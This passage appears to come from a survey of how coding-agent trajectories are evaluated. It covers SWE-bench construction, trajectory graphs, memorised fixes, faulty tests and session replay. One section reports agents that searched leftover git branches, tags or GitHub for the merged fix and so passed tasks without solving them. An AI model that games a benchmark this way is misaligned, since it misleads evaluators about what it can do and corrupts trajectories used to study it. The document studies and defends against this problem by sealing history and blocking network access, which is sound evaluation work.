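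Some correct fixes also differ from the reference. TRAJEVAL reports 106 successful runs with edit recall below 0.8. In some of the ten zero-recall runs inspected, the agent had fixed the bug in a different file. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that all successful models shared at least one edited function on every one of 350 issues, especially since it also reports that 0.6% of those issues had fixes in entirely separate files. The comparison between models covers only issues that several models solved. Harder issues might allow more variety, but there are no successful runs to show it.

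One remedy is to build the reference from several successful runs. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes SWE-Explore, a benchmark of 848 problems, each with at least two successful attempts by strong models. The researchers extract the files and lines that those runs examined, and treat passages that several runs share as useful context. This gives agents credit for reading code that the fix doesn't change. But if strong models share a pointless habit, such as opening the same configuration file every time, the reference will include that file too. *The Devil Is in the Interface* used a similar rule for relevant files, and the rule seldom flagged reading that people had judged unhelpful.

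A reference patch can mislead a language-model judge too. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a system for finding the step where a failed run went wrong. It picked the exact step in 52.0% of cases without the reference patch and 49.0% with it, whereas simpler methods that read the whole log in one pass did better with the patch. The gap is small, but the paper plausibly suggests that the patch draws the judge's attention towards the code it changes and away from earlier mistakes in planning or exploration.

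### Turning a log into a graph

Graphectory, described in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does not use a reference patch. It turns each run into a graph whose nodes are distinct actions. Calls with the same type and arguments share a node. One kind of edge connects each action to the next in time, and another connects actions on a larger unit, such as a directory, to actions on something inside it, such as a file.

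Take a six-step run on the redirect bug.

| Step | Action | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a script that reproduces the bug | Localization |
| 2 | Run the script | Localization |
| 3 | Print sessions.py | Localization |
| 4 | Edit sessions.py | Patching |
| 5 | Run the script again | Validation |
| 6 | Submit | General |

Steps 2 and 5 are the same action, so the graph has five nodes, with an edge from the edit back to the script. A step's phase depends on context, so running a script counts as looking for the bug before the first edit and as checking the fix afterwards. Liu and colleagues then drop the general steps and compress the rest into a short string, here three localization steps, one patching step and one validation step. They can compare these strings across thousands of runs or against the plan in the agent's prompt.

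The phase rule is simple enough to apply the same way every time, but it can mislabel an agent's purpose. If an agent makes a trial edit early and then runs tests to find the real fault, the rule will classify those tests as validation. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) still argues for fixed rules, on the ground that a model-based monitor is more flexible but less repeatable.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents a browser tool for these graphs and measures 3,973 runs. Claude Sonnet 4's logs averaged 144,587 lines with SWE-agent and 2,004 with OpenHands, a 72-fold difference, but the graphs averaged 46 and 60 nodes. Nearly all of the difference in log length therefore came from formatting and repeated material, and the OpenHands runs had slightly more distinct actions. OpenHands' prompt also asks for more steps than SWE-agent's, so differences between the graphs can't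 be attributed to the tools alone.

Five people used the graph viewer and SWE-agent's command-line viewer for tasks such as finding a run that repeats one command at least 20 times. They gave 21 correct answers out of 25 with the graph viewer and 2 out of 25 with the command-line viewer. However, everyone used the graph viewer second, and Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may suit visual search. A short script could also complete most of the tasks.

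### What counts as one action?

Suppose an agent types this into a shell:

`grep -rl "old_name" src | xargs sed -i 's/old_name/new_name/g'`

This single call finds every file that contains a name and replaces the name in all of them, without the agent ever reading the code. An agent that writes Python can put a search, ten reads, an edit and a test run into one block. With Ada's tools, the ten reads alone would take ten turns. So a count of steps measures different things under different interfaces.

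TRAJEVAL's data show that call counts from different tools cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 averaged 30.7 calls per task with SWE-agent, 24.2 with OpenHands and 13.5 with the bare shell of LiveSWEAgent, and failed on a similar number of issues with each. It chained more commands together when it made fewer calls, using 0.22 pipes per shell command with SWE-agent, 0.56 with OpenHands and 0.75 with LiveSWEAgent. Qwen3-Coder-480B, by contrast, made about 50 calls with either SWE-agent or the bare shell.

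Liu and colleagues deal with this by splitting compound commands into their parts. This is fairly easy for a shell pipeline, but much harder for a Python program that determines which files to open while it runs. Splitting also hides the fact that the two halves of the command above were a single decision, and that the agent had no chance to look at the list of files before changing them. An evaluator needs to count model turns to study decisions and operations to study the work done.

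Comparing sets also avoids the problem, because sets do not depend on how the agent divided its work into steps. TRAJEVAL's precision and recall compare sets, and *The Devil Is in the Interface* does the same for files with the Jaccard distance. This distance needs no reference patch, but it is sensitive to how much each agent reads. If one agent opens 4 files and another opens the same 4 and 8 more, the distance is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller set instead gives 4/4, which shows that the second agent opened every file the first did, so it is worth reporting both measures. The choice of unit also matters, because two agents that read different functions in the same file have a distance of zero when the sets contain files.

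Ma and colleagues avoid absolute counts by comparing runs only within one configuration. For error rates, they take every pair of one resolved and one unresolved run and compute

$$r = 1 - \frac{2U}{n_1 n_2}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of resolved and unresolved runs, and U is the number of pairs in which the resolved run had the higher error rate. With 40 resolved runs, 10 unresolved ones and U = 100, r is 1 − 200/400 = 0.5, so in this configuration fewer errors go with success. They then compare the sign of r between configurations. In 47 configurations, resolved runs had lower error rates, and in 48 they had higher ones.

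Ma and colleagues conclude that the same signal can mean opposite things in different agents. For example, a long stretch of errors may mean that one agent is making the problem worse and that another is persistently trying to repair it. An even split between positive and negative effects of error rate could also arise from noise if error rates had almost no effect in any configuration, though leaving out effects near zero reduces this risk. Shorter runs and fewer returns to earlier patterns were more consistent signals, each associated with success in at least 88% of configurations.

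They also find that the harness explains 64% of the variation in how run length relates to success, while the model family explains 10%. These figures overstate the difference because there are 43 harnesses and only six model families, and having more categories raises the share explained by chance. When they shuffled the harness labels at random, the labels still explained 33% on average, well below the actual 64%.

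### When typed tools are worth their cost

Translation works only on what the log contains. It can't restore calls that a parser dropped, and if the log records only that an agent ran a script, translation can't recover which files the script opened. The container could record file access while the agent works, but that record still wouldn't show which lines of those files reached the model. Translation also can't add decisions that the harness never required, such as the scope that Ada's agent must state when it concludes.

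Published logs also reflect the choices of the people who produced them. Ma and colleagues took their logs from public submissions, where developers enter their best configurations and few models appear in many harnesses. They could compare harnesses running the same model for only three models, each with six to eight harnesses, and those harnesses differ in prompts and limits as well as tools.

Typed tools are therefore worth their drawbacks when the question depends on fine detail, such as whether an agent reads on from the line where it last stopped. Ada's transition codes need exact line ranges for every read, which typed calls always supply and shell logs supply only sometimes. Typed tools are also worth using in small studies, where a few misread commands could change the result. Translation is better for studying which files or functions agents reach over thousands of runs by agents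 that people actually use. Unlike typed tools, it can also show what an agent does with a shell.

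## Real repositories frozen at a commit: SWE-bench and its successors

Most of the coding trajectories discussed so far come from SWE-bench or one of its successors. These benchmarks bound the agent's environment more than its actions. The agent usually has a full shell, but it works on a copy of a real project frozen just before someone fixed a known bug, and hidden tests check its patch. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, including three of Ada's six repositories (Requests, Flask and scikit-learn).

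### How one task is made

Suppose that after a redirect to another site, Requests keeps sending a header it should have dropped. A user reports the bug in a GitHub issue. A contributor later submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes) containing a fix and a new test, and a maintainer merges it. SWE-bench's pipeline turns this episode into a task.

1. It checks that the maintainers merged the pull request, that the pull request refers to the issue (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and that it changes a test file.
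2. It records the base commit, which is the state of the project on which the contributor built the change.
3. It splits the change in two. The edits to test files become the hidden tests, and the rest becomes the reference patch.
4. It builds the task description from the issue's title and text. It leaves out anything written after the contributor's first commit, since later comments might give away the solution.
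5. It installs the project and runs the tests before and after applying the reference patch. At least one test has to go from failing to passing.

These filters reduced 93,139 pull requests to 11,407 candidates and then to 2,294 tasks. For Requests, 2,344 pull requests yielded 44 tasks.

Let F be the set of tests that the reference patch turns from failing to passing, and P the set that passed both before and after it. An agent's patch δ gets the score

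$$\text{resolved}(\delta) = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} \mathbf{1}[\,t \text{ passes after } \delta\,]$$

so a single failing test makes the score zero. The median task has 51 tests in P but only one in F, which means that one test often decides whether the bug counts as fixed.

The code at each commit depends on particular versions of other packages, so each task also needs a matching environment. SWE-bench moved its evaluation to Docker containers in June 2024, according to OpenLM's copy of the project's README. A container packages the files with the installed software, and anyone can start an identical copy.

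The successors keep this format. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers checked its 500 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) requires longer changes across several files, and people have checked and supplemented its task descriptions. Its 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial repositories (*SWE-at-Scale*, 2026). Zhang, He and colleagues automated the whole construction of SWE-bench Live so that they could add new issues every month (*SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 2025).

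### What stays real and what goes

The code keeps its real size and structure, and the average SWE-bench project has 438,000 lines of non-test code. The agent gets the issue text as a user wrote it for the maintainers, even if details are missing, and can run the code to reproduce the bug.

However, the agent can't ask the person who reported the bug what they meant, and no reviewer comments on its first attempt. The requirements are fixed as of one day, whereas in the real project they might have changed as people discussed the issue. The environment also has no live services, and it shouldn't include later commits.

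The pass rate on SWE-bench Verified overstates how often an agent's first attempt is ready to merge, because the benchmark has no reviewers. METR (2026) recruited maintainers to review agents' patches along with the original human fixes. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Those patches are not necessarily useless, since in ordinary work an agent could revise them after review.

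### Later commits left in the container

Git stores a project's history as commits in a database beside the working files. Checking out the base commit resets the files but leaves the database unchanged. Jimenez and colleagues copied whole repositories, with all their branches and tags, because a project's developers might later rewrite its history and destroy a base commit. The copies therefore also contained the fixes, and an agent with a shell could find them with one command.

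*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a run in which the agent searched every branch for the name `ensure_type`, looking for a reference implementation, and found recent commits that dealt with the task. Someone had reported the same loophole in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025. Poolside also found it in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder form of it because its designers had removed other branches but left tags that could lead to the solution.

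The maintainers of the original SWE-bench issued a fix in 2025 and said the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing trajectories.

Later figures are much larger. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had an agent audit runs on SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. According to GMagazine's summary of the study, looking up the merged fix online was far more common (57%) than finding it in git history (9%), so removing only the later commits from a benchmark doesn't prevent the more common kind of retrieval.

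The 63% of successful runs that retrieved a fix made up about 55 points of Opus's 87.1%, but the score fell by only 14 points, so Opus could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the 14 points may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Retrieval does more harm to the trajectories than to the score, because more than half of the successful runs recorded a search for somebody else's fix and would mislead anyone using them to study how the model diagnoses bugs.

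Even after the later branches are deleted, agents can still find the fix through tags, git's log of earlier positions and orphaned commits. Superconductor, a software vendor, found agents using GitHub's command-line tool to look for the original pull request. It now removes all history except what leads up to the base commit, and it blocks direct web access. Agents can still use the remaining history to look up why a developer wrote a line, which is a normal part of the work.

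### Fixes seen in training

A sealed container can't stop a model from using fixes it learned before the run. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing tasks from before that year with newer ones. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. They concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing newer versions of a project, though with scores that low, any effect of memorization would have been hard to detect.

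OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave direct evidence of memorisation. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for a Django login bug from a fragment of the issue text. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix after receiving only the task's ID. In an ordinary run, GPT-5.2 also solved a Django task whose hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. Its reasoning included the recollection that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

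These examples show that models remember some fixes, but not how many. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count them in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. People revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether its answers contained details it had not yet received. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of Verified's tasks, and recall of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence that a model had memorised the answer, because the larger figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django could often guess from the issue.

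### The same agents on disguised repositories

Chen and colleagues then tested how much familiarity helps. They disguised Verified's repositories in four ways, by rewording the issue, renaming the project's own files, classes and functions, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting code near the bug without changing its behaviour. For the last two, they kept a disguised version only if the working features still passed their tests and the bug was still there.

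A translator in the interface replaces names in everything the agent reads, then restores the original names in the agent's commands before the container executes them. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might appear as `LedgerSuite`. The agent is mini-SWE-agent, which uses only a shell.

| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, disguised | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11, then 20 |
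| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20, then 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46, then 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51, then 92 |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its row isn't comparable with the others. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2.0 points.

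The researchers categorized the extra actions of two models, and 82% and 84% of those actions were spent navigating, searching, reading and probing the code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. An agent's exploration can therefore look much more efficient in famous code than it would be elsewhere. The disguise also affected reading tasks. On 144 questions about three repositories, it raised the number of actions by 18% for GPT-5.4-mini and 43% for DeepSeek, while answer quality fell by 4.6 and 0.6 points out of 100, respectively.

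But renaming removes meaning as well as familiarity. A programmer can infer that `QuerySet` has something to do with queries, but couldn't infer that from `LedgerSuite`. A translator could also introduce errors. To check whether the disguise makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a project that continuously collects new GitHub issues. All 110 were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model resolved 17.27% with or without the disguise.

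That result is weaker than it looks, because a 17.27% success rate on 110 tasks is only 19 successes. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and a proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, too few to detect reliably. The action counts are more persuasive. The disguise increased the model's actions by 76% on Verified but only 8% on the new tasks, as expected if it mainly removes familiarity.

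Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same harness and settings on SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench Live. It resolved 43.20% of Verified and 19.25% of Live. They suspect overfitting to the older benchmark, but the tasks also differ. Reference patches in Live average 103 lines over 3.3 files, compared with 33 lines over 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. Nobody screened Live's tasks by hand for clear descriptions and fair tests.

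Comparisons within Live avoid some of these differences. The model resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the other 1,103, even though the shared projects were larger. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in five. The resolution rate also showed no clear trend across issues from early 2024 to early 2025, although the model came out in February 2025 and is very unlikely to have seen the latest of them in training. Memory of individual fixes therefore probably explains little of the fall from 43% to 19%.

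### Tests that reject correct patches

Contributors write tests to check their own fixes, and SWE-bench uses the same tests to judge every other fix. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found two common problems with this.

In one task, the agent must make the code checker Pylint use type hints when it draws diagrams. The reference patch adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The issue never mentions this name, so a correct patch that uses another one fails with an import error. Jimenez and colleagues had a filter meant to exclude such tasks, but it missed this one. In another task, the original pull request fixed three problems in a function of the algebra library SymPy. The tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only one of the problems.

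OpenAI reviewed the 138 Verified tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, so the sample was not random. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had tests that were too specific, 18.8% had tests for unstated features, and 5.1% had other faults.

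Across the whole benchmark, the flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500, plus any among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. In June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, had judged Verified's error rate to be relatively low. The two assessments are compatible, because flawed tasks become a larger share of the remaining failures as models solve the sound ones. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs that it had memorized them.

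OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter screened all of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, using the task descriptions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 for closer review.

| Reviewers of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 |
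|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher's final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two and, unlike the 59.4%, describes the whole public set. It could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

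Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. This is possible because "broken" also covers tasks whose tests are too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A model can also pass an overly strict test if it remembers or looks up the original fix. Faulty tests can therefore raise or lower a score, so adding the broken tasks back is not enough to correct it.

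### Packages that change under a frozen commit

A commit freezes a project's own code, but often not the packages it depends on. If a project asks for a package without naming a version, the installer fetches the newest one, which may not work with code from two years earlier, and tests then fail whatever the agent does. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it listed unreliable set-up among the original benchmark's faults.

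SWE-bench originally used one hand-built environment for each release of a project, as a compromise between accuracy and effort. Zhang and colleagues build one for each task. A language-model agent reads the project's instructions, installs the software and tries to make the tests pass. It installs packages through a "time machine", a server that offers only versions published before the base commit. The researchers then run the tests several times and drop any task whose results vary.

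A stored container's packages no longer change, but rebuilding the container from its recipe can give a different result. For example, Poolside found that SWE-PolyBench's published containers no longer had the leaked history, but the code for building them still did. A stored container can also behave differently on another organisation's machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch has validated on its own infrastructure.

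### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Example | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New issues every month | SWE-bench Live | Fixes seen in training | Scores from different months cover different tasks |
| Private repositories | Commercial part of SWE-Bench Pro | Training and online lookup | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test |
| New tasks in public projects | DeepSWE | Published fixes | Experts have to write every task and solution |
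| Disguised code | *Schrödinger's Code Repository* | Familiar names and layout | Less natural code, and a translator that can fail |
| Synthetic bugs | SWE-smith | Shortage of tasks | The bugs may not resemble those that people make |
| Sealed history, no network | Cursor's restricted runs | Fixes found during the run | No online documentation |

Sealing takes the least effort of these options because evaluators can apply it to existing tasks, and the loss of realism is modest if the agent keeps the earlier history. It should probably be the default. To keep documentation available, evaluators could store copies of the relevant pages in the container.

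Monthly updates became practical only with automation. Zhang and colleagues note that 68 annotators took about a year to build the 1,632 tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, whereas their pipeline produced 1,319 tasks from 93 projects with hardly any manual work. The pipeline accepts a task if the reference patch consistently makes a failing test pass. The faulty Pylint and SymPy tasks also meet that condition, so new tasks can have the same faults. New tasks also stay fresh only until developers train the next model.

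The designers of SWE-Bench Pro bought code from startups for its private part. Secrecy keeps the fixes off the web, but it also prevents the kind of outside audit that found faults in the public part. *SWE-at-Scale* describes DeepSWE as having 113 new tasks in 91 public projects, with solutions that nobody has merged into those projects. DeepSWE's designers chose the tasks themselves instead of taking them from user complaints. SWE-smith is much larger, with 50,000 tasks, but these are synthetic and further from real work. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such tasks capture the full complexity of human-written bugs.

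## Re-running recorded coding sessions: byte-identical replay and Trace2Eval

Once a repository is frozen, anyone can rerun an agent's recorded commands and check whether they give the same results. The strictest standard is byte identity. A coding trajectory is "execution-reproducible" if applying the recorded edits to the commit that preceded the session produces exactly the files the session committed, and rerunning the recorded shell commands in the same directory prints exactly the same characters, including error messages.

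The idea comes from reproducible builds, a practice in software security. If anyone can compile the public source code and get the same file, byte for byte, nobody can slip a backdoor into the published program unnoticed. Similarly, if replaying an agent's edits reproduces the same files, an outsider can confirm that the edits account for the commit. If replaying its commands also gives the same output, the results the agent relied on didn't depend on a temporary state of one machine.

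### Checking one session

Suppose an agent fixes the redirect bug in Requests with four calls. It runs the tests and sees one fail, reads part of sessions.py, edits the file, and runs the tests again. A checker re-runs these calls from the base commit, including the edit, because the second test run passes only if the edit has been made. It then compares the resulting files with the committed ones.

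A public Python program of about 120 lines checks logs against this standard. It reruns each shell call and compares the output strings exactly, but it can check edits only if the user supplies the repository. In its sample output, a log of two trivial commands gets an overall verdict of "True" even though the program had no repository and checked no edits. Reports should therefore give the shell and edit results separately.

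The redirect session would probably fail byte-identical replay. If the test runner first printed "3 passed in 0.42s" and now prints "3 passed in 0.45s", the outputs differ by one character, even though the bug and the fix are the same.

### How often sessions replay

Edits replay well if the agent makes them through editing tools. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) replayed the edit calls from successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the replayed files matched the submitted patch exactly in 96.7% of runs.

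The rate would probably be lower for agents that edit through a shell. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a replay program that recognises some common forms of shell edit but doesn't execute arbitrary shell or Python commands. If an agent writes a script that changes ten files, those changes are missing from the reconstructed intermediate states.

Replaying edits can answer questions that are hard to settle by reading the log. Goel and colleagues traced each block of the final patch to the step that wrote it, then removed blocks one at a time and reran the tests. The tests still passed after removing any one of 3,987 code blocks, but only 154 of these came from steps where the agent was exploring or reproducing the bug. Very little of the unneeded code was therefore forgotten debugging code, although this result depends partly on a language model's labels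 for the steps.

Re-running commands reproduces the recorded results less often. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-executed 94 runs of the shell-only mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, in fresh containers without network access. Most were failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved. After every step, a program compared the output, the return code and the set of changed files with the record. Every step matched in 70 runs (74%).

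This standard is looser than byte identity, because 26 rules masked values such as timestamps, durations, temporary paths and process numbers before the comparison. The byte-identical rate can only be lower. The researchers fixed the rules on scripted trial runs before they ran the agent, so they couldn't add masks afterwards to make particular sessions match.

Long sessions have more chances to fail. If each command matched independently with probability q, a session of T commands would replay with probability

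$$q^{T}$$

Runs in this study averaged about 61 steps, and 0.995^61 is about 0.74, so a whole-session replay rate of 74% is compatible with 99.5% of individual commands matching. At the same per-command rate, only about 22% of 300-step sessions would replay. Real mismatches are not independent, since a project whose tests print random values will produce them repeatedly, but a replay rate is still hard to interpret without knowing how long the sessions were.

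Shen and colleagues needed exact replay so that they could restart the agent from points inside a failed run and measure how often it still succeeded. They tested 95 steps that language-model judges had marked as the point where a run first went wrong. At 64 of these steps, the measured success rate didn't drop. The exact share is uncertain because, with as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, they could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points. They also had to discard the sessions that didn't replay, so the findings describe projects with fairly predictable output.

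### What breaks identity

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | The test runner prints how long it took | Mask times, or give the program a fixed clock |
| Random numbers | A test draws random inputs, or Python lists a set of names in a new order | Set the random seeds before recording |
| Network | A web page has changed or its server is down | Store the responses |
| Temporary paths and memory addresses | A test writes to a new numbered folder each time | Mask them |
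| Package versions | An install command without a version number fetches a newer release | Keep the container, and store the packages the session downloads |
| Parallel work | Two tests finish in a different order | Run them one at a time |
| Unrecorded state | The session used a settings file outside the repository | Save the whole container |

Some of these remedies must be in place before the session runs. A researcher can mask a timestamp years later but can't recover a random seed that was never recorded.

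Masks also hide information. A rule that ignores every hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) will miss changes caused by different code as well as those caused only by a date in the file. Khatchadourian recommends removing formatting differences deliberately and not discarding fields just to raise an agreement score. Shen and colleagues reduce the risk by comparing the changed files as well as the printed text.

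A failed replay can be useful too, since it shows that a result depended on something missing from the log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system with a permissive and a strict replay mode. If part of the agent's own program reads the clock, permissive replay still succeeds, but strict replay fails and identifies the event responsible.

### Recording at the network layer

A different approach is to record everything that reaches the agent's program over the network. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a command-line tool that does this with a proxy, a program placed between the agent and the network. During the original run, the proxy stores every request and response, including those exchanged with the model. For a replay, the tool runs the agent's program again with no outside connection. The proxy computes a key from each new request,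 finds the stored request with the same key and returns its response.

Because the model's responses are stored too, a developer can step through a failure repeatedly without paying for model calls.

Local commands don't go through the proxy, so they run again during replay and their output can change. In the redirect session, the tests run inside the container and print 0.45 seconds where the log has 0.42. The agent's program includes that output in its next request to the model, which then differs from the recorded request. Unless the matching rule allows the difference, the proxy has no response to return. The system in *The Log is the Agent* avoids this problem by storing tool results as well as model responses, so it doesn't need to run the tests again.

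Mudasiru tested 250 replays across five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0 and a 98.3% drop in median time per step. If the replays were independent trials, zero failures would put the true failure rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. But the replays come from only five workloads, so the evidence for an unfamiliar agent is closer to five trials than to 250.

A working lookup of stored responses should produce perfect fidelity, so achieving it shows that the software stores and returns responses correctly. The live services might still respond differently today, and the model might make different choices if asked again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes tamper-evident records of agent runs, accordingly claims determinism only for the mode that substitutes stored model responses.

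### Agreement is not correctness

A replay can match the original run perfectly even if the agent did the task badly. In Shen and colleagues' study, the failed runs replayed exactly, with the same incorrect patches.

Khatchadourian's framework for financial agents, DFAH (Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness), separates these questions. It compares repeated live runs at several levels of detail: the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, their arguments and their results. Agreement on the full record implies agreement on the order of tools, which implies agreement on the set. The final decision doesn't fit into this ranking, because two runs can call the same tools in the same order and decide differently.

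Some of the 2,957 recorded runs show that agreement can mean little. A Granite model without tool use scored 100% for agreement on its tool sequence in 50 compliance cases because every sequence was empty. When the program that read the agents' answers couldn't find a valid decision, it recorded "investigate" by default in the compliance task and "quarantine" in the data-repair task. Three unreadable answers would therefore count as three matching decisions, and the stored records don't show which decisions were defaults.

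In one data-repair case, a trade had a negative price, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose "quarantine" in all three runs. It also called the tool that escalates a case to a human, but only in the first run. An evaluator comparing only decisions would have missed the escalation, which might matter more to a bank than the "quarantine" label.

Checking correctness requires a separate reference, such as a test suite or an expert's answer. DFAH also proposes checking whether the evidence an agent saw supports its claims, but the existing logs couldn't be used for that because the software had rewritten the records with empty tool outputs in cases where the decision had changed.

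### Rebuilding a session nobody froze

So far, the starting files have been available, but when people use a coding agent on their own projects, the service's log usually contains only the parts of files that the agent read. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) try to rebuild the missing starting point from such logs so that other agents can attempt the same request.

Trace2Eval sampled about 20,000 sessions from online traffic in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each session on six scales, including the type of task, the technical field and the user's role. An algorithm then chose 300 candidates with nearly the same mix of labels as the coding sessions. For example, 1,046 of the coding sessions were bug fixing, so the target was 300 × 1,046/14,603, or about 21.5, and the selected set has 22.

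At each step, the algorithm picks the session τ that best fills the remaining gaps:

$$\text{Deficit}(\tau) = \sum_{a} \frac{\max(t_a - c_a,\, 0)}{\max(t_a,\, 1)}$$

For each scale a, t_a is the target for this session's category and c_a is the number of sessions already chosen in that category. A session scores highly if several of its categories are short of their targets. Five automated votes on each candidate, human review of close cases, and further balancing of the mix reduced the 300 candidates to 129 tasks.

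In an invented session on a user's shop software, the agent reads all of orders.py and lines 1 to 40 of payments.py, then runs a test, which fails. It installs the httpx package, edits payments.py and runs the test again. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, the recovery goes roughly as follows.

1. One agent copies the contents that the log shows, so orders.py is complete and the first 40 lines of payments.py are exact. It leaves out files that the session itself created.
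2. A second agent writes the rest of payments.py, guided by the request, the log and the way other files use it. A third downloads any public datasets or model files.
3. Another agent works out which packages the user already had. A package that worked before any installation belongs in the starting container. In this session, httpx doesn't, because the agent installed it later.
4. The system starts the container and replays the recorded calls in order, including the installation and the edit.
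5. A judge compares each new result with the recorded one and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Low scores direct repairs to the files or the container, and the replay starts again.

The system usually allows up to three rounds of replay, after which a person checks the result.

### The replay score

Let m_t be the judge's score for call t, and let I be the set of calls that received a score. The replay score is their average:

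$$\text{ReplayScore} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{t \in I} m_t$$

Shi and colleagues report a mean replay score of 0.9175 across 132 environments, of which 119 scored at least 0.8. They also report that human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt workspaces (82.6%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 91%). Both results come from calibration samples, not from the 129 benchmark tasks. The second sample included another 11 workspaces that needed file recovery and aren't counted in the 46. If reviewers had rejected all 11, the acceptance rate would have been 67%.

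A high average score is much easier to reach than byte identity. For example, two sessions of ten calls can both average 0.92 without either being byte-identical. In session A, nine results are identical and score 1 each, and the judge gives the tenth 0.2, so the average is (9 + 0.2)/10 = 0.92. In session B, every result differs only in a printed duration, and the judge gives each one 0.92.

| Standard | Session A | Session B |
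|---|---|---|
| Byte identity | Fails | Fails |
| Byte identity with durations masked | Fails | Passes |
| Replay score | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Session B's environment is sound, but session A's may not be, depending on which call failed. If the tenth call is the test that reproduces the user's bug, and it now stops because a file is missing, a new agent would be working on a different problem. The average gives this test the same weight as a directory listing. In a session of 50 calls, if this test scored 0 and every other call matched, the session would still score 0.98.

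Requiring byte-identical replay of users' logs would be impractical, since even carefully frozen benchmarks don't always achieve it. Each session's lowest score and its share of calls that match exactly after masking would be easy to report beside the average, and would distinguish the two sessions in the table.

The repair loop seems to help. Among calibration cases with scores from before and after refinement, the mean rose from 0.8192 to 0.9175. A smaller comparison covered 29 cases, grouped by their score after the system had fixed only build and start-up problems. The full process raised the mean from 0.53 to 0.82 for the hardest group, but the mean fell from 0.99 to 0.93 for the easiest.

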